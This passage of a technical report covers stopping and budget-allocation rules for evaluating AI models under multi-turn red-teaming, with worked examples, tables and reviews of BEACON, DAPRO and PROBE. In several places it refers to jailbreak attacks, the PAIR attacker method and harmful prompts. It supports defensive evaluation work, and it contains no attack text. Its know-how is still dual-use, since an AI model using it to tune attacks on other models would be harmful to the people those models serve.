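This holds because the greedy rule closes part of its gap to the best rule at every step. Suppose the best rule's k tests could still add G to the results so far. With diminishing returns, k tests can add at most k times the gain from the best single test available now, so that test must gain at least G/k on average. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, and after k steps less than 1/e of it remains. With twice as many tests as the best rule, the greedy rule achieves at least 86% of the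 best rule's result.

Repeated independent sampling can meet both premises. Suppose the evaluator wants to find as many prompts as possible that produce at least one unsafe reply, and each prompt's unsafe rate is unknown, constant and unrelated to the others. A safe reply lowers the expected gain from sampling that prompt again, and an unsafe reply reduces it to zero. The guarantee applies because the expected gain never rises.

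The second premise can fail for the same samples if the evaluator has a different target. On JailbreakBench, after a refusal, the expected reduction in variance from sampling that prompt again rose from 0.019 to 0.023. The 63% guarantee therefore does not cover Kher and colleagues' method, although the greedy version performed well in most of their tests.

Adaptive submodularity is a poor fit for individual turns of a conversation. Golovin and Krause name two features that their theory does not directly handle, and conversations can have both. One is synergy, where several choices are worth more together than separately, as when a fourth message works only after three preparatory ones. The other is that a choice may change the underlying state instead of just revealing it, and each message in a conversation changes what the target model responds to next. Golovin and Krause show that some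 problems without adaptive submodularity are so hard that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best result.

Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, use a measure called the adaptive submodularity ratio to extend the guarantees to a wider class of problems. An evaluator relying on this extension would still need to show that the ratio is high enough for their conversations.

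### Two conversations and six turns

A small example shows how looking only one step ahead can go wrong. An evaluator has six turns to divide between two conversations, and unused turns have no value. Conversation A has a hazard of 0.10 on every turn. Conversation B has a hazard of 0 on its first three turns and 0.5 on the fourth. Each conversation ends when its event occurs, and the evaluator knows all the hazards.

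The greedy rule compares 0.10 with 0 and gives the first turn to A. As long as A has no event, the comparison stays the same, so A keeps getting the next turn. The rule moves to B only if A's event occurs, and B can then reach its fourth turn only if A's event came on the first or second turn. An evaluator who plans ahead gives B four turns and A two:

| Plan | Chance of A's event | Chance of B's event | Events on average |
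|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47 | 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Four turns for B, two for A | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Looking two or three turns ahead does not help because B's first three turns are worth nothing by themselves. A rule that looks four turns ahead chooses B because the chance of an event is 50% in B and 34% in A.

The greedy rule achieves 82% of the best result here, but it is not guaranteed to do so in other cases. If A's hazard were 0.001 instead of 0.10, the greedy rule would find 0.007 events on average, and the other plan would find 0.502, about 70 times as many.

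A greedy decision to continue is safe when the alternative is to stop the whole test. In this example the alternative is another conversation, so continuing with A can be a mistake despite the earlier asymmetry.

A greedy rule can handle this example if it compares gain per turn over blocks of turns. Four turns of B give 0.5 events, or 0.125 per turn, and one turn of A gives 0.10, so the rule chooses B first and then uses the last two turns on A. To set up the blocks, however, the evaluator has to know that B's fourth turn is the important one.

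A greedy rule may find many failures with few sampled turns and still leave the evaluator unable to estimate how common failures are over the full horizon. If it always drops conversations with a certain history, the later turns of those conversations have a reach probability of zero.

### The case for greedy rules

Greedy rules take little computation because the evaluator needs only the expected gain from one more step for each available prompt or conversation. A full plan has to allow for every possible sequence of results, and with ten possible results at each of 20 steps there are 10²⁰ sequences. Greedy rules are also easy to explain and check, since a reader can see the gain and cost behind each decision.

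An evaluator can avoid most of the computation needed to look further ahead by using the greedy rule until it would stop. In a single conversation, the greedy rule's decisions to continue are correct, so the evaluator needs a two-step calculation only when the greedy rule would stop, and a three-step calculation only when the two-step rule would stop too.

Greedy rules still need good estimates of the next step, and the rule that Hsu and Shekhar tested did not always have them. Under Golovin and Krause's assumptions, moderate errors weaken the guarantee but don't remove it. If the rule still always chooses a test with at least half the best available gain, the guarantee falls from 63% to 39%.

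A longer plan also needs these estimates for every later step, usually from less evidence. In the six-turn example, the longer plan depends on B's hazard on turn four, which the evaluator can check only by using four of the six turns. If that hazard is below 34%, the greedy rule finds more events. If the evaluator expects 50% and the true figure is 20%, the longer plan finds 0.39 events on average and the greedy rule finds 0.51.

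## Rules optimised over the whole horizon

A whole-horizon rule determines whether to take the next turn by taking into account the value of every later decision. The standard way to find one is *backward induction*, which starts at the last turn, where no later decisions remain, and works back to the first.

### Working backward from the last turn

Suppose a conversation can run for at most four turns, with a hazard of 0 on the first three and 0.5 on the fourth. The evaluator gains 10 if the event occurs and loses 1 for each turn. The greedy rule stops at once because the first turn has an expected gain of 0 and a loss of 1.

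To work backward, the evaluator begins just before turn four. That turn has an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and costs 1, so the conversation is worth 4 at that point. Turn three gains nothing itself, but it leads to a position worth 4, and so on back to the start:

| Position | Expected gain from the next turn | Value of the position after it | Cost | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before turn 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
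| Before turn 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Before turn 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Before turn 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Continuing is worth 1 at the start and stopping is worth 0, so the evaluator should run the conversation.

In general, let hₜ be the hazard on turn t, v the value of the event and c the cost of a turn. The value of the conversation just before turn t, if the evaluator makes the best decision from there on, is

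Vₜ = max{0, hₜv + (1 − hₜ)Vₜ₊₁ − c},

and it is 0 after the horizon. The 0 inside the brackets is the value of stopping. The greedy rule uses the same formula without Vₜ₊₁.

Early turns can also show whether later ones are worth running. Suppose that by the end of turn two, half of the conversations contain a partial concession. The hazard on turn four is 0.9 in those and 0.1 in the others, so the average is still 0.5. With a concession, the conversation is worth 8 before turn four and 7 before turn three. Without one, turn four only breaks even and turn three is a loss, so the evaluator stops. The average value after turn two is 3.5, and subtracting the cost of the first two turns leaves 1.5 at the start. A fixed plan of four turns is still worth 1, so being able to stop early adds 0.5.

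Abraham Wald used this method in the 1940s, before it had its current name, to derive optimal sequential tests. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) characterised the best rule for a general problem in which a decision-maker can, at each stage, either stop and choose an action or take another observation at a cost. For two actions, independent observations and a constant cost per observation, the best rule has the form of Wald's ratio test, which continues sampling while the evidence lies between two limits. These limits come from the cost of an observation and the loss from a wrong decision, whereas the limits of 20 and 1/20 in the earlier example came from error rates.

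Richard Bellman named the general method dynamic programming in 1950. Under his *principle of optimality*, given in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the situation the first decision led to, whatever that decision was. The evaluator can therefore work out what to do at turn four before considering turn three.

### A price for each turn

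Most evaluators have a fixed budget for many conversations and no obvious value to assign to an event. A turn used on one conversation is not available to the others, so backward induction would have to cover every combination of positions across the conversations. With a horizon of eight turns, each of 100 conversations can be at any of nine positions, from zero to eight turns taken, which gives 9¹⁰⁰ combinations, or more than 10⁹⁵.

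The usual way around this is to put a price on turns. The evaluator picks a price λ, measured in events per turn, and solves each conversation separately as if every turn cost λ. If the resulting rules use more turns than the budget allows on average, the evaluator raises the price, and if they use fewer, lowers it. In mathematical terms λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. With a budget of B turns, the evaluator maximises

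E[events] − λ × (E[turns] − B),

which is a sum of separate terms for each conversation, plus the constant λB.

With a penalty of 0.11 per turn, the conversation with hazards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.5 is worth 0.39 before turn four, 0.28 before turn three, 0.17 before turn two and 0.06 at the start, so the evaluator runs it. With a penalty of 0.13, it would be worth −0.02 at the start. The break-even penalty is 0.125, because the conversation takes four turns and produces half an event on average. A conversation with a steady hazard of 0.10 is worth running only up to a penalty of 0.10. Penalties between 0.10 and 0.125 therefore favour the long conversation, which the greedy rule passed over when it had to divide six turns between these two.

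Suppose the evaluator has 100 conversations of each kind. With a budget of 200 turns, the threshold is 0.125 events per turn, and the rule runs a random half of the long conversations. With 600 turns, the threshold falls to 0.10. The rule then runs all the long conversations and uses the other 200 turns on the steady ones, for an average of 50 + 20 = 70 events. No rule with this average budget can do better, because 600 turns at 0.10 events each give 60 events, and the 100 long conversations can add at most 0.1 events each above that rate, or 10 in total.

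The break-even price rises as a conversation progresses. After three clean turns, the long conversation needs only one more turn to yield an expected 0.5 events, so it is worth continuing at any price below 0.5 events per turn. An evaluator whose budget tightens during the test should therefore cut new conversations before nearly complete ones.

The square-root rule for fixed lengths rests on the same principle, since it equalises the gain from the last sample on each prompt. But applying a single threshold for that gain to every conversation keeps the total number of turns within budget only on average, so an evaluator with a strict budget needs a reserve. It also assumes that turns can move freely between conversations. Maor Lotan and colleagues instead require expected use to stay within the allowance after every task in a stream, so an evaluator cannot borrow steps from later tasks. If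 the hazards are unknown but similar across conversations, an early conversation also helps the evaluator decide how to handle the rest, and solving each conversation separately ignores that benefit.

### Planning for a precise estimate

The best plan is different if the evaluator wants to estimate a failure rate. Suppose failures appear only on turn ten and the budget averages five turns per conversation. A greedy rule based on variance never starts a conversation, because the first turn does not reduce the variance.

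The evaluator could toss one fair coin before each conversation and run all ten turns or none. Alternatively, they could stop with the same probability before every turn, including the first. To use five turns on average, that probability has to be about 13%. For 1,000 planned conversations and a true failure rate of 10%, the two plans compare as follows:

| | One coin at the start | Constant chance of stopping |
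|---|---|---|
| Conversations that reach turn ten | 500 | 245 |
| Turns spent on them | 5,000 | 2,450 |
| Turns spent on conversations that stop earlier | 0 | 2,550 |
| Censoring weight | 2 | 4.1 |
| Typical error | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

A plan that treats all conversations alike cannot achieve a weight below 2. Every conversation that reaches turn ten has used ten turns, so if the average is five turns, at most half of them can reach turn ten. The constant chance of stopping is also the weakness of Davidov and colleagues' Naive design.

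Making the whole decision at the start is best only if the early turns reveal nothing. Suppose that by the end of turn two, the target model has begun to give way in half of the conversations. Of these, 19% will fail on turn ten, compared with 1% of the firm ones, so the overall rate is still 10%. The evaluator can now let the reach probability of turn ten depend on what has happened:

| Plan | Chance of running turns 1–2 | Chance of reaching turn 10 if giving way | Chance of reaching turn 10 if firm | Typical error |
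|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.38 points |
| Run two turns of everything, then choose | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 1.35 points |
| Coin at the start, then choose | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.23 points |

All three plans use five turns on average. The last plan, which is the best possible, starts 70% of the conversations, always continues those in which the model is giving way, and continues 28% of those in which it is holding firm. Running two turns of every conversation is barely better than the coin, because those turns use 40% of the budget. If the sign were meaningless, running two turns of every conversation would be clearly worse than the coin, with a typical error of 2.1 points.

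The weights stay known in all three plans, but finding the best probabilities requires knowing how often each kind of conversation fails, which is usually what the evaluation is meant to measure. DAPRO, which also sets reach probabilities from the replies, has to use estimates.

### BEACON: a whole-horizon rule that looks like a greedy one

For some problems, the evaluator can do all the backward induction in advance and reduce it to a simple comparison. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that samples several answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers). The aim is to maximise the expected best score minus a penalty of c for each sample.

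If the distribution of scores were known, the greedy rule would be optimal, and Kalayci and colleagues use it as the benchmark for their own method, which has to learn the stopping threshold as it samples. *BEACON* treats the scores as normally distributed with an unknown mean and spread. Another answer may then beat the best score so far, and it may also show that the scores vary more than expected, which makes further sampling more attractive. The greedy rule accounts only for the chance of a better score on the next answer.

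Wan and colleagues show that four numbers contain everything relevant to the decision: the best score so far z, the estimated mean μ, the estimated spread σ and the number of samples taken. The best rule is to continue if

h((z − μ)/σ) > c/σ.

The function h falls as the best score rises, and it also depends on how many samples have been taken and how many remain. Its values come from backward induction over all the remaining samples, although the rule has the form of a one-step comparison of gain with cost. The system computes a table of these values once and looks up the right entry after each answer. For the same standardised best score, h is higher when more samples remain, so the rule favours further sampling more strongly early on.

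In the main experiment, the system took at least 3 and at most 32 samples per question. The tasks included 120 mathematics problems from three sources. With one of the two reward models, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy with 32 samples | Accuracy with *BEACON* | Average samples with *BEACON* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

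The differences in accuracy correspond to roughly one problem. Wan and colleagues also adjusted c until *BEACON* used the same average number of samples as a fixed design, which is the search for a price described above. At equal cost, *BEACON* had higher accuracy and higher scores. Another analysis shows how the price controls the budget:

| Cost per sample | Average samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
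| 0.01 | 28.4 | 54.2% |
| 0.05 | 18.6 | 53.4% |
| 0.10 | 12.8 | 52.9% |
| 0.20 | 8.2 | 51.8% |
| 0.50 | 4.1 | 47.8% |

Elsewhere the paper lists 12.8 samples and 52.9% accuracy at a cost of 0.05, so the exact figures are uncertain. It is still plausible that samples after the first 13 or so add little.

These experiments do not show how much looking ahead contributes, because none of the comparison methods was a greedy rule with the same model of the scores. Looking ahead contributes nothing in the version Wan and colleagues describe for success-or-failure outcomes, where sampling ends at the first success. That version calculates the highest cost per sample at which continuing is worthwhile. Because the problem is monotone, this cost equals the predicted chance of success on the next sample, which is also the greedy rule's threshold.

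*BEACON* was built to find good answers, and its stopping decisions would often be wrong for an evaluator looking for rare failures. If the first three scores are nearly the same, σ is small and c/σ is large, so sampling stops. This happened on about a quarter of one set of hard competition problems, where the answers were consistently poor. Three nearly identical refusals would also stop sampling, although they are very little evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The method also assumes that samples are independent, so it does not apply to the turns of one conversation.

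### Learning when to quit from recorded conversations

The closest work on whole conversations comes from telephone sales. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) trained a language model to monitor a call and decide whether the salesperson should end it and ring someone else. The model, which they call a stopping agent, does not speak to the customer.

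The data were 11,627 calls in which a European telecommunications firm offered its mobile customers an electricity contract. Only 5.5% ended in a sale, and failed calls took up 82% of the time. Much of that time could have been saved, because a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the first 60 seconds of each transcript ranked the test calls by risk of failure, and none of the riskiest 60% ended in a sale.

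Manzoor and colleagues value time by the average number of sales it would produce if spent on new calls. At a 5.5% success rate and 195 seconds per call, 30 seconds is worth about 0.0085 sales. Subtracting this value is equivalent to applying a penalty for each turn.

They then used the known outcome of each recorded call to work out when quitting would have been best, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to imitate those decisions. With these costs, it is best to quit a failed call at the first opportunity and never quit a successful one. The training labels are therefore the same as those for predicting the outcome, and don't reflect the value of waiting for more evidence.

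The researchers set a threshold at each decision point for how confident the agent must be before it quits. They tune the last threshold first, on separate calls, then keep it fixed while they tune the one before it, and so on. This is backward induction applied to thresholds. With eight decision points and 100 candidate values for each, it takes 800 trials, whereas testing every combination would take 10¹⁶.

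On 2,438 test calls with 132 sales, two versions gave these results:

| When the agent may quit | Sales kept | Call time saved | Change in expected sales if the time goes to new calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 90 seconds | 128 | 36% | +33% |
| 30, 60 and 90 seconds | 110 | 54% | +37% |

According to the paper's abstract, the 54% saving preserved nearly all sales, but that is true only of the more cautious version. The faster version lost 22 sales, a sixth of the total, and came out ahead only because of projected sales from new calls. That projection assumes there are plenty of similar customers to call. No salesperson used the agent on live calls.

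The value assigned to saved time is probably also too low for the faster version. Salespeople made about 1.0 sale per hour of call time without the agent and would have made about 1.9 with it. If the agent also screened the new calls, each saved hour would be worth more than Manzoor and colleagues assumed, and the best rule would end calls more readily.

Simpler rules did worse than the agent. Ending every call at a fixed time led to lower expected sales than the salespeople achieved, whichever time was used. A sequence of three outcome classifiers, built on the same language model and used at the same three points, beat the salespeople. Comparing the agent with these classifiers is the closest either study comes to testing whether looking ahead helps. However, the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds for accuracy and the agent's for reward, so the agent's advantage may come from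 taking call time into account rather than from looking ahead.

The agent performed less well under new conditions. In a campaign six months later, aimed at customers of a cheaper brand, the faster version kept 68% of the sales instead of 83%, and the expected gain fell from 37% to 16%. An evaluator who trains a stopping rule on one target model and applies it to another should expect a similar drop in performance.

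An evaluator could not use such an agent to estimate a success rate. Counting the sales in the faster version's calls would give 4.5% instead of 5.4%. Weighting cannot correct this. The agent always quits once its confidence passes the threshold, so some kinds of call have a reach probability of zero.

### The size of the problem

Backward induction requires a value for every possible situation. In a conversation, the situation is the whole transcript, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ transcripts of 1,000 tokens. Bellman called this kind of growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

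Rust (2018), in *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?*, explains that the curse is unavoidable for some problems but not for all. For problems with a finite set of choices, such as continuing or stopping, he had proved that a random-sampling method needs computing time that grows at most in proportion to (d/ε)⁴, where d is the number of quantities that describe the situation and ε is the permitted error. This is far slower than exponential growth, but it may not help with raw text. Manzoor and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning method, which learns by trial and error, and represented each transcript by 3,072 numbers. With that many quantities and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 10¹⁸. The reinforcement learning method increased expected sales by 4% at best, and two of its three versions reduced them.

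In practice, the evaluator can simplify the problem. If the evaluator describes a conversation only by its turn number and a risk rating of low, medium or high, a horizon of eight turns gives 24 situations, few enough to solve in a spreadsheet. The evaluator can also split a large problem into small ones. Rust describes a steel company whose stock decisions formed one problem with 18,000 dimensions, which researchers approximated by about 9,000 two-dimensional problems. A penalty for each turn similarly lets the evaluator treat each conversation as a separate problem. The resulting rule is optimal for the simplified problem but can be poor for the real one if the risk rating omits information relevant to stopping.

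### Wrong hazards and accumulated errors

A wrong estimate of a later hazard can make a whole-horizon rule do worse than stopping at once. In the four-turn example, the plan is worth 10h − 4, where h is the true hazard on turn four. It breaks even at h = 0.4 and loses 2 per conversation at h = 0.2. The greedy rule cannot make this loss, though it also misses the gain when h is above 0.4. If the true hazard were 0.5, an estimate from twenty complete pilot conversations would have a typical error of 0.11, which is more than the 0.1 distance to the break-even point.

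Manzoor and colleagues avoid modelling how a conversation will develop, which they consider hard to do accurately. Their method still needs thousands of recorded conversations that ran to their natural end, and an evaluator who has always stopped at turn four has no records of later turns.

Errors also build up as the plan gets longer, because each value depends on the estimates for all later turns. When an estimate is too low, the plan stops there and the value counts as zero, but when it is too high, the whole error passes back to earlier turns, so the errors don't cancel out. Suppose every turn has a true net value of zero, events are so rare that few conversations end early, and the estimate of each turn's net value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The true value of any plan is then zero, but the estimated value averages 0.2 when planning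 one turn ahead and 0.87 when planning eight. The evaluator can detect this overestimate by testing the finished rule on conversations that weren't used to build it.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes the *one-time look-ahead rule*, which captures some of the benefit with less planning. At each turn, the rule compares stopping now with running to each fixed later turn, and continues if any of those lengths is better. With a horizon of eight, that takes at most eight comparisons per turn. In the four-turn example, the rule starts the conversation. In the version with concessions, it also stops after turn two if there has been no concession, so it achieves the full 1.5.

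The one-time rule fails when a conversation is worth starting only because the evaluator can quit. Suppose the hazard on turn four is 0.7 after a concession and 0 otherwise. Running all four turns is worth −0.5 on average, and every shorter fixed length also has a negative average value, so an evaluator following the one-time rule never starts. But running two turns and continuing only after a concession is worth 0.5.

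## Stopping that reacts to the conversation and keeps a guarantee

An evaluator can let the replies influence when a conversation stops and still get an unbiased estimate, as long as the evaluator tosses a coin to decide on each continuation. The replies may change the probability of continuing, but it must always be known and above zero. The evaluator then weights each event by the chance of having seen it, as with a single toss before the conversation.

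### An alarming first reply

Suppose half of conversations begin with an alarming reply, in which the target model starts to go along with a harmful request, and the other half begin with a bland one. Later, 40% of the alarming conversations produce an unsafe reply, compared with 2% of the bland ones, so the overall rate is 21%. The evaluator can continue only half of the conversations.

They could continue every conversation with a probability of 0.5. Alternatively, they could use 0.8 after an alarming reply and 0.2 after a bland one, which costs the same if both kinds have equally many turns left. An unsafe reply then counts 1.25 times in an alarming conversation and 5 times in a bland one, and the average is still correct:

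0.5 × 0.8 × 0.40 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21.

Unequal probabilities give a lower variance, however. Each conversation contributes its weight if the evaluator sees an unsafe reply, and 0 otherwise. The mean square of this contribution is 0.21 × 2 = 0.42 with equal probabilities and 0.5 × 0.40 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.30 with unequal ones. Subtracting 0.21² leaves variances of 0.376 and 0.256. About 680 conversations with unequal probabilities therefore give as precise an estimate as 1,000 with equal ones.

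This gain depends on reading the first reply correctly. The overall rate is 21% in each row below, but the first reply predicts the later risk well, not at all, or in the wrong direction:

| Unsafe later, after an alarming reply | Unsafe later, after a bland reply | Variance with 0.5 for all | Variance with 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 0.376 | 0.256 |
| 21% | 21% | 0.376 | 0.612 |
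| 2% | 40% | 0.376 | 0.968 |

The estimate is unbiased in every row, so a wrong reading only reduces precision. An evaluator with doubts can choose less extreme probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4. These would give about half of the gain if the sign is as good as the evaluator hopes, and only about 5% more variance if it is useless.

The sign can come from a classifier or even a person's hunch, as long as the evaluator turns it into a probability and records that probability before tossing the coin.

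### Several decisions in one conversation

If the evaluator tosses a coin after every reply, the reach probability of a turn is the product of all the continuation probabilities before it. Writing κₛ for the probability of continuing after turn s,

πₜ = κ₁ × κ₂ × … × κₜ₋₁.

If a conversation continues with probability 1 after turn one, 0.8 after turn two and 0.5 after turn three, the reach probability of turn four is 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An unsafe reply there has a censoring weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5.

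To see why this works, suppose the target model made all its random choices in advance and the evaluator uncovers the conversation one turn at a time. The event time and the continuation probabilities are then fixed, and only the coin flips that decide whether to continue are random. If the event occurs on turn t, the evaluator sees it with probability πₜ and counts it as 1/πₜ, so it contributes exactly 1 on average. A conversation without an event contributes 0. The average over all conversations is therefore the true rate, whatever the shape of the hazard and however strongly the turns depend on one another.

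Static designs require the stopping point to be independent of the event time for a given prompt. In the example, the stopping point and event time are related, because alarming conversations both run longer and fail more often. Here, the coin only has to be independent of the later replies, given the conversation so far.

The evaluator needs to use the right weight for each conversation. Davidov and colleagues warned against reacting to the replies because their method uses one probability per prompt. In the example, half of the conversations continued on average. If the evaluator therefore gave every observed failure a weight of 2, the estimate would be 32% instead of 21%.

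The same weights can calibrate a lower predictive bound. To check a bound of 20 turns, the evaluator counts the events before turn 20 and weights each by the reach probability of the turn on which it occurred. Coin tosses that would have followed the event don't affect its weight.

For convenience, the evaluator can draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each conversation and continue as long as the next turn's reach probability is at least that number. In the example with reach probabilities of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.4, a draw of 0.55 lets the conversation reach turn three but not turn four. This gives the same reach probabilities as separate coins, and the evaluator can store the draws so others can check them. Whoever rates the replies must not see the draw, because they could then choose a rating that produces the decision they want.

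### Keeping the weights under control

Repeated tosses can make the weights very large. Even with a continuation probability of 0.8 at each decision, the reach probability after ten decisions is 0.107 and the weight is 9.3. With a probability of 0.5, the weight is 1,024. A conversation that looks bland for many turns and then fails can therefore dominate the estimate.

One remedy is a floor on the reach probability. If the floor is 0.1, then once a conversation's reach probability falls to that level, the evaluator stops tossing coins and runs the conversation to the horizon, so no weight can exceed 10. The evaluator can also toss coins less often, for example only after turns two and five. The earlier comparison with a constant chance of stopping showed that another toss is useful only if the replies since the last one have revealed something.

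Even with a floor, a few conversations may have much larger weights than the rest. This can weaken the coverage guarantee of Davidov and colleagues, because the possible shortfall in their formula grows almost in proportion to the largest weight. *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) addresses this problem by introducing DAPRO, which allocates the budget in response to the conversation and has a coverage bound that scales with the square root of the mean weight. The paper's experiments cover agent tasks, jailbreaks, toxic replies and retrieval errors.

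A bound based on the mean weight is possible because only one kind of error is dangerous. A lower predictive bound fails its target when the evaluator underestimates how often it is wrong. Each calibration prompt contributes either 0 or its weight, never a negative number, so one very large weight can push the estimate far too high but cannot drag it far below the truth. The chance of a serious underestimate therefore depends on the mean square of the contributions, which is at most the mean weight. Maor Lotan and colleagues use this kind of argument in their proofs for PROBE. For n independent prompts and a candidate bound chosen beforehand, it shows that with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the estimated error by no more than

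√(2 × mean weight × ln(1/δ) / n).

With 20,000 prompts and δ at 5%, this compares with the earlier formula as follows:

| Weights | Mean weight | Shortfall based on the largest weight | Shortfall based on the mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for every prompt | 2.0 | 4.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 1.5 for 99% of prompts, 50 for 1% | 2.0 | 87 points | 2.4 points |

In the second row, the largest weight makes the older guarantee worthless, even though the estimate is typically off by only about 0.3 points. The mean-weight version also covers the level that the calibration search selects. The search tests the levels in order, so it can end at a level that is too risky only if it gets past the first such level, and the formula limits the chance of that.

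### The forecast behind the coin

A stopping rule that reacts to the model's replies needs a forecast that changes with them. Maor Lotan and colleagues generated the conversations for their instruction-following test with the procedure used earlier by Davidov and colleagues and by Feldman and Romano.

They sampled 10,000 instruction-following tasks from the AutoIF dataset and 10,000 harmful prompts from a red-teaming dataset. Qwen 2.5 14B talked to the target model using PAIR, a method in which one model keeps rewriting its request based on the target's replies. It acted as an attacker on the harmful prompts, and on the AutoIF tasks it tried to help the target satisfy all the instructions. Conversations could last up to 200 turns.

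After each turn without an event, the forecasting model reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability that the event will first occur on each later turn, and the probability that it will not occur within 200 turns. The researchers trained the model on 4,000 prompts, which could take up to 800,000 turns if few conversations ended early. They set aside another 3,000 prompts for calibration and 3,000 for testing.

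An evaluator can turn such a forecast into continuation probabilities by applying the static designs' square-root rule after a reply. The probability of continuing should be proportional to √(risk / remaining turns), where risk is the forecast chance of the event. With the same number of turns left, risks of 40% and 2% give probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, close to the 0.8 and 0.2 in the example.

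The replies also affect how many conversations continue. If 70% of first replies are alarming instead of 50%, continuing those conversations with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.2 would continue 62% overall, which exceeds the budget of 50%. The evaluator can stay within budget by waiting for all the first replies and then scaling the probabilities down to about 0.65 and 0.16. The weights remain correct because the evaluator still sets each probability before the toss. But each conversation's probability now depends on the replies in the others, so a guarantee that assumes independent conversations no longer applies automatically.

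### PROBE and tasks that arrive in a stream

PROBE, by Maor Lotan and colleagues, runs or skips each task as a whole, reacting to earlier tasks instead of to the current replies. It produces upper predictive bounds, such as "this task should take the agent at most 60 steps", for tasks that arrive one at a time. Because it revises these bounds as results come in, its guarantee does not require the tasks to be independent or to come from a fixed distribution, unlike that of the static designs.

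The paper describes an organisation whose employees use an AI agent and sometimes give up before it succeeds. Employees are likely to abandon tasks that are going badly, and stopping for that reason invalidates the weights. PROBE corrects this by continuing a random selection of the abandoned runs in a sandbox, up to the predicted bound. If employees abandon 40 runs and each has a one in four chance of being continued, about ten will continue, and each will represent four abandoned runs. The evaluator doesn't need to know why an employee gave up, and only the additional steps count towards the budget. The paper's experiments did not test this, because every run started from zero.

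#### Correcting for errors nobody saw

PROBE starts from adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the bounds after every task. With a target of 90%, a task that exceeds its bound raises later bounds by 0.9 units, and a task that stays within its bound lowers them by 0.1 units. These changes cancel out when 10% of the tasks exceed their bounds.

A skipped task gives no information about whether the bound was right. The simplest correction counts it as no error and multiplies every observed error by its weight. PROBE adds the prediction-based correction described earlier, where the prediction is now the probability that the task would exceed its bound. Suppose the reach probability is 0.25 and the prediction is 15%. The pushes are then:

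| Outcome | Weights only | With PROBE's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Task skipped | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Task run, finished within the bound | −0.10 | −0.55 |
| Task run, exceeded the bound | +3.90 | +3.45 |

If the true chance of exceeding the bound is 30%, both versions raise the bounds by 0.20 on average, even though the prediction was half the true figure. The correction lowers the variance by about 18%. With weights only, the bounds fall slightly after every skipped task until an observed error raises them sharply. With the correction, a skipped task raises the bounds if its predicted risk is above 10% and lowers them if it is below.

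#### Looking one task ahead

Before each task, PROBE uses the forecast to simulate each of a range of reach probabilities within its budget. It simulates how long the task might take, whether the coin flip would result in the task running, and how the bounds would then change. It calculates the resulting coverage gap and chooses the probability with the smallest average gap.

This calculation is greedy because it puts no value on saving steps for later tasks. The running budget partly offsets this by limiting how many steps PROBE can use on any one task. The reach probability also has a floor. The evaluator can be sure of meeting it on every task only if the floor is no higher than the allowance per task divided by the longest possible run. With an allowance of 15 steps and runs of up to 300, the highest such floor is 0.05, which permits weights of up to 20.

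The total number of steps can exceed the expected number if the coins happen to favour long tasks. For 1,000 tasks with an allowance of 25 steps each and bounds of up to 200 steps, Maor Lotan and colleagues' formula limits the excess to about 5,700 steps over the 25,000-step budget, with 95% confidence. They also describe a version with a strict cap, which runs every task to its bound and stops when the remaining budget is too small for the next one. This version has no coverage guarantee for the tasks after that point.

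The coverage guarantee is weak for streams of this length. One part of the possible shortfall grows with the square root of the largest permitted weight. With 1,000 tasks, a floor of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this part is about 35 percentage points, and it would still be nearly 8 points if every task ran. A second part depends on how the bounds moved during the run. The measured coverage is therefore better evidence for PROBE than the theorem is.

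#### The three tests

The three tests measured different things, and only one of them involved an agent working towards a success that a program checked:

| Test | Tasks | What counted as the event time |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Recorded attempts to fix GitHub issues | Number of logged entries in the attempt, whether or not it succeeded |
| Document retrieval | Medical search queries | Number of documents marked as relevant to the query |
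| Instruction following | AutoIF tasks | Number of turns until the reply satisfied every instruction |

The first two are reasonable tests of the statistics, because PROBE requires only a number to predict and a limit on how much of it the evaluator can observe. They are less informative about predicting when an agent will succeed. In the software data, an agent that gave up after 40 entries has an event time of 40, although it might have needed much longer to succeed or might never have succeeded.

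PROBE also outperformed the calibrated baseline on the instruction-following tasks, as it had in the first two tests. The total number of turns used on these tasks stayed close to the limit of 25 per task throughout the stream.

The most detailed figures are for software engineering, with a target of 90%, an allowance of 15 steps per task and ten repetitions of 1,000 tasks:

| Method | Coverage | Average upper bound | Steps allotted in total |
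|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated predictions | 81.7% | 80 | 80,262 |
| Weights only | 84.2% | 85 | 15,008 |
| Weights, with a penalty for skipped tasks | 97.4% | 258 | 13,774 |
| PROBE | 89.5% | 113 | 14,820 |

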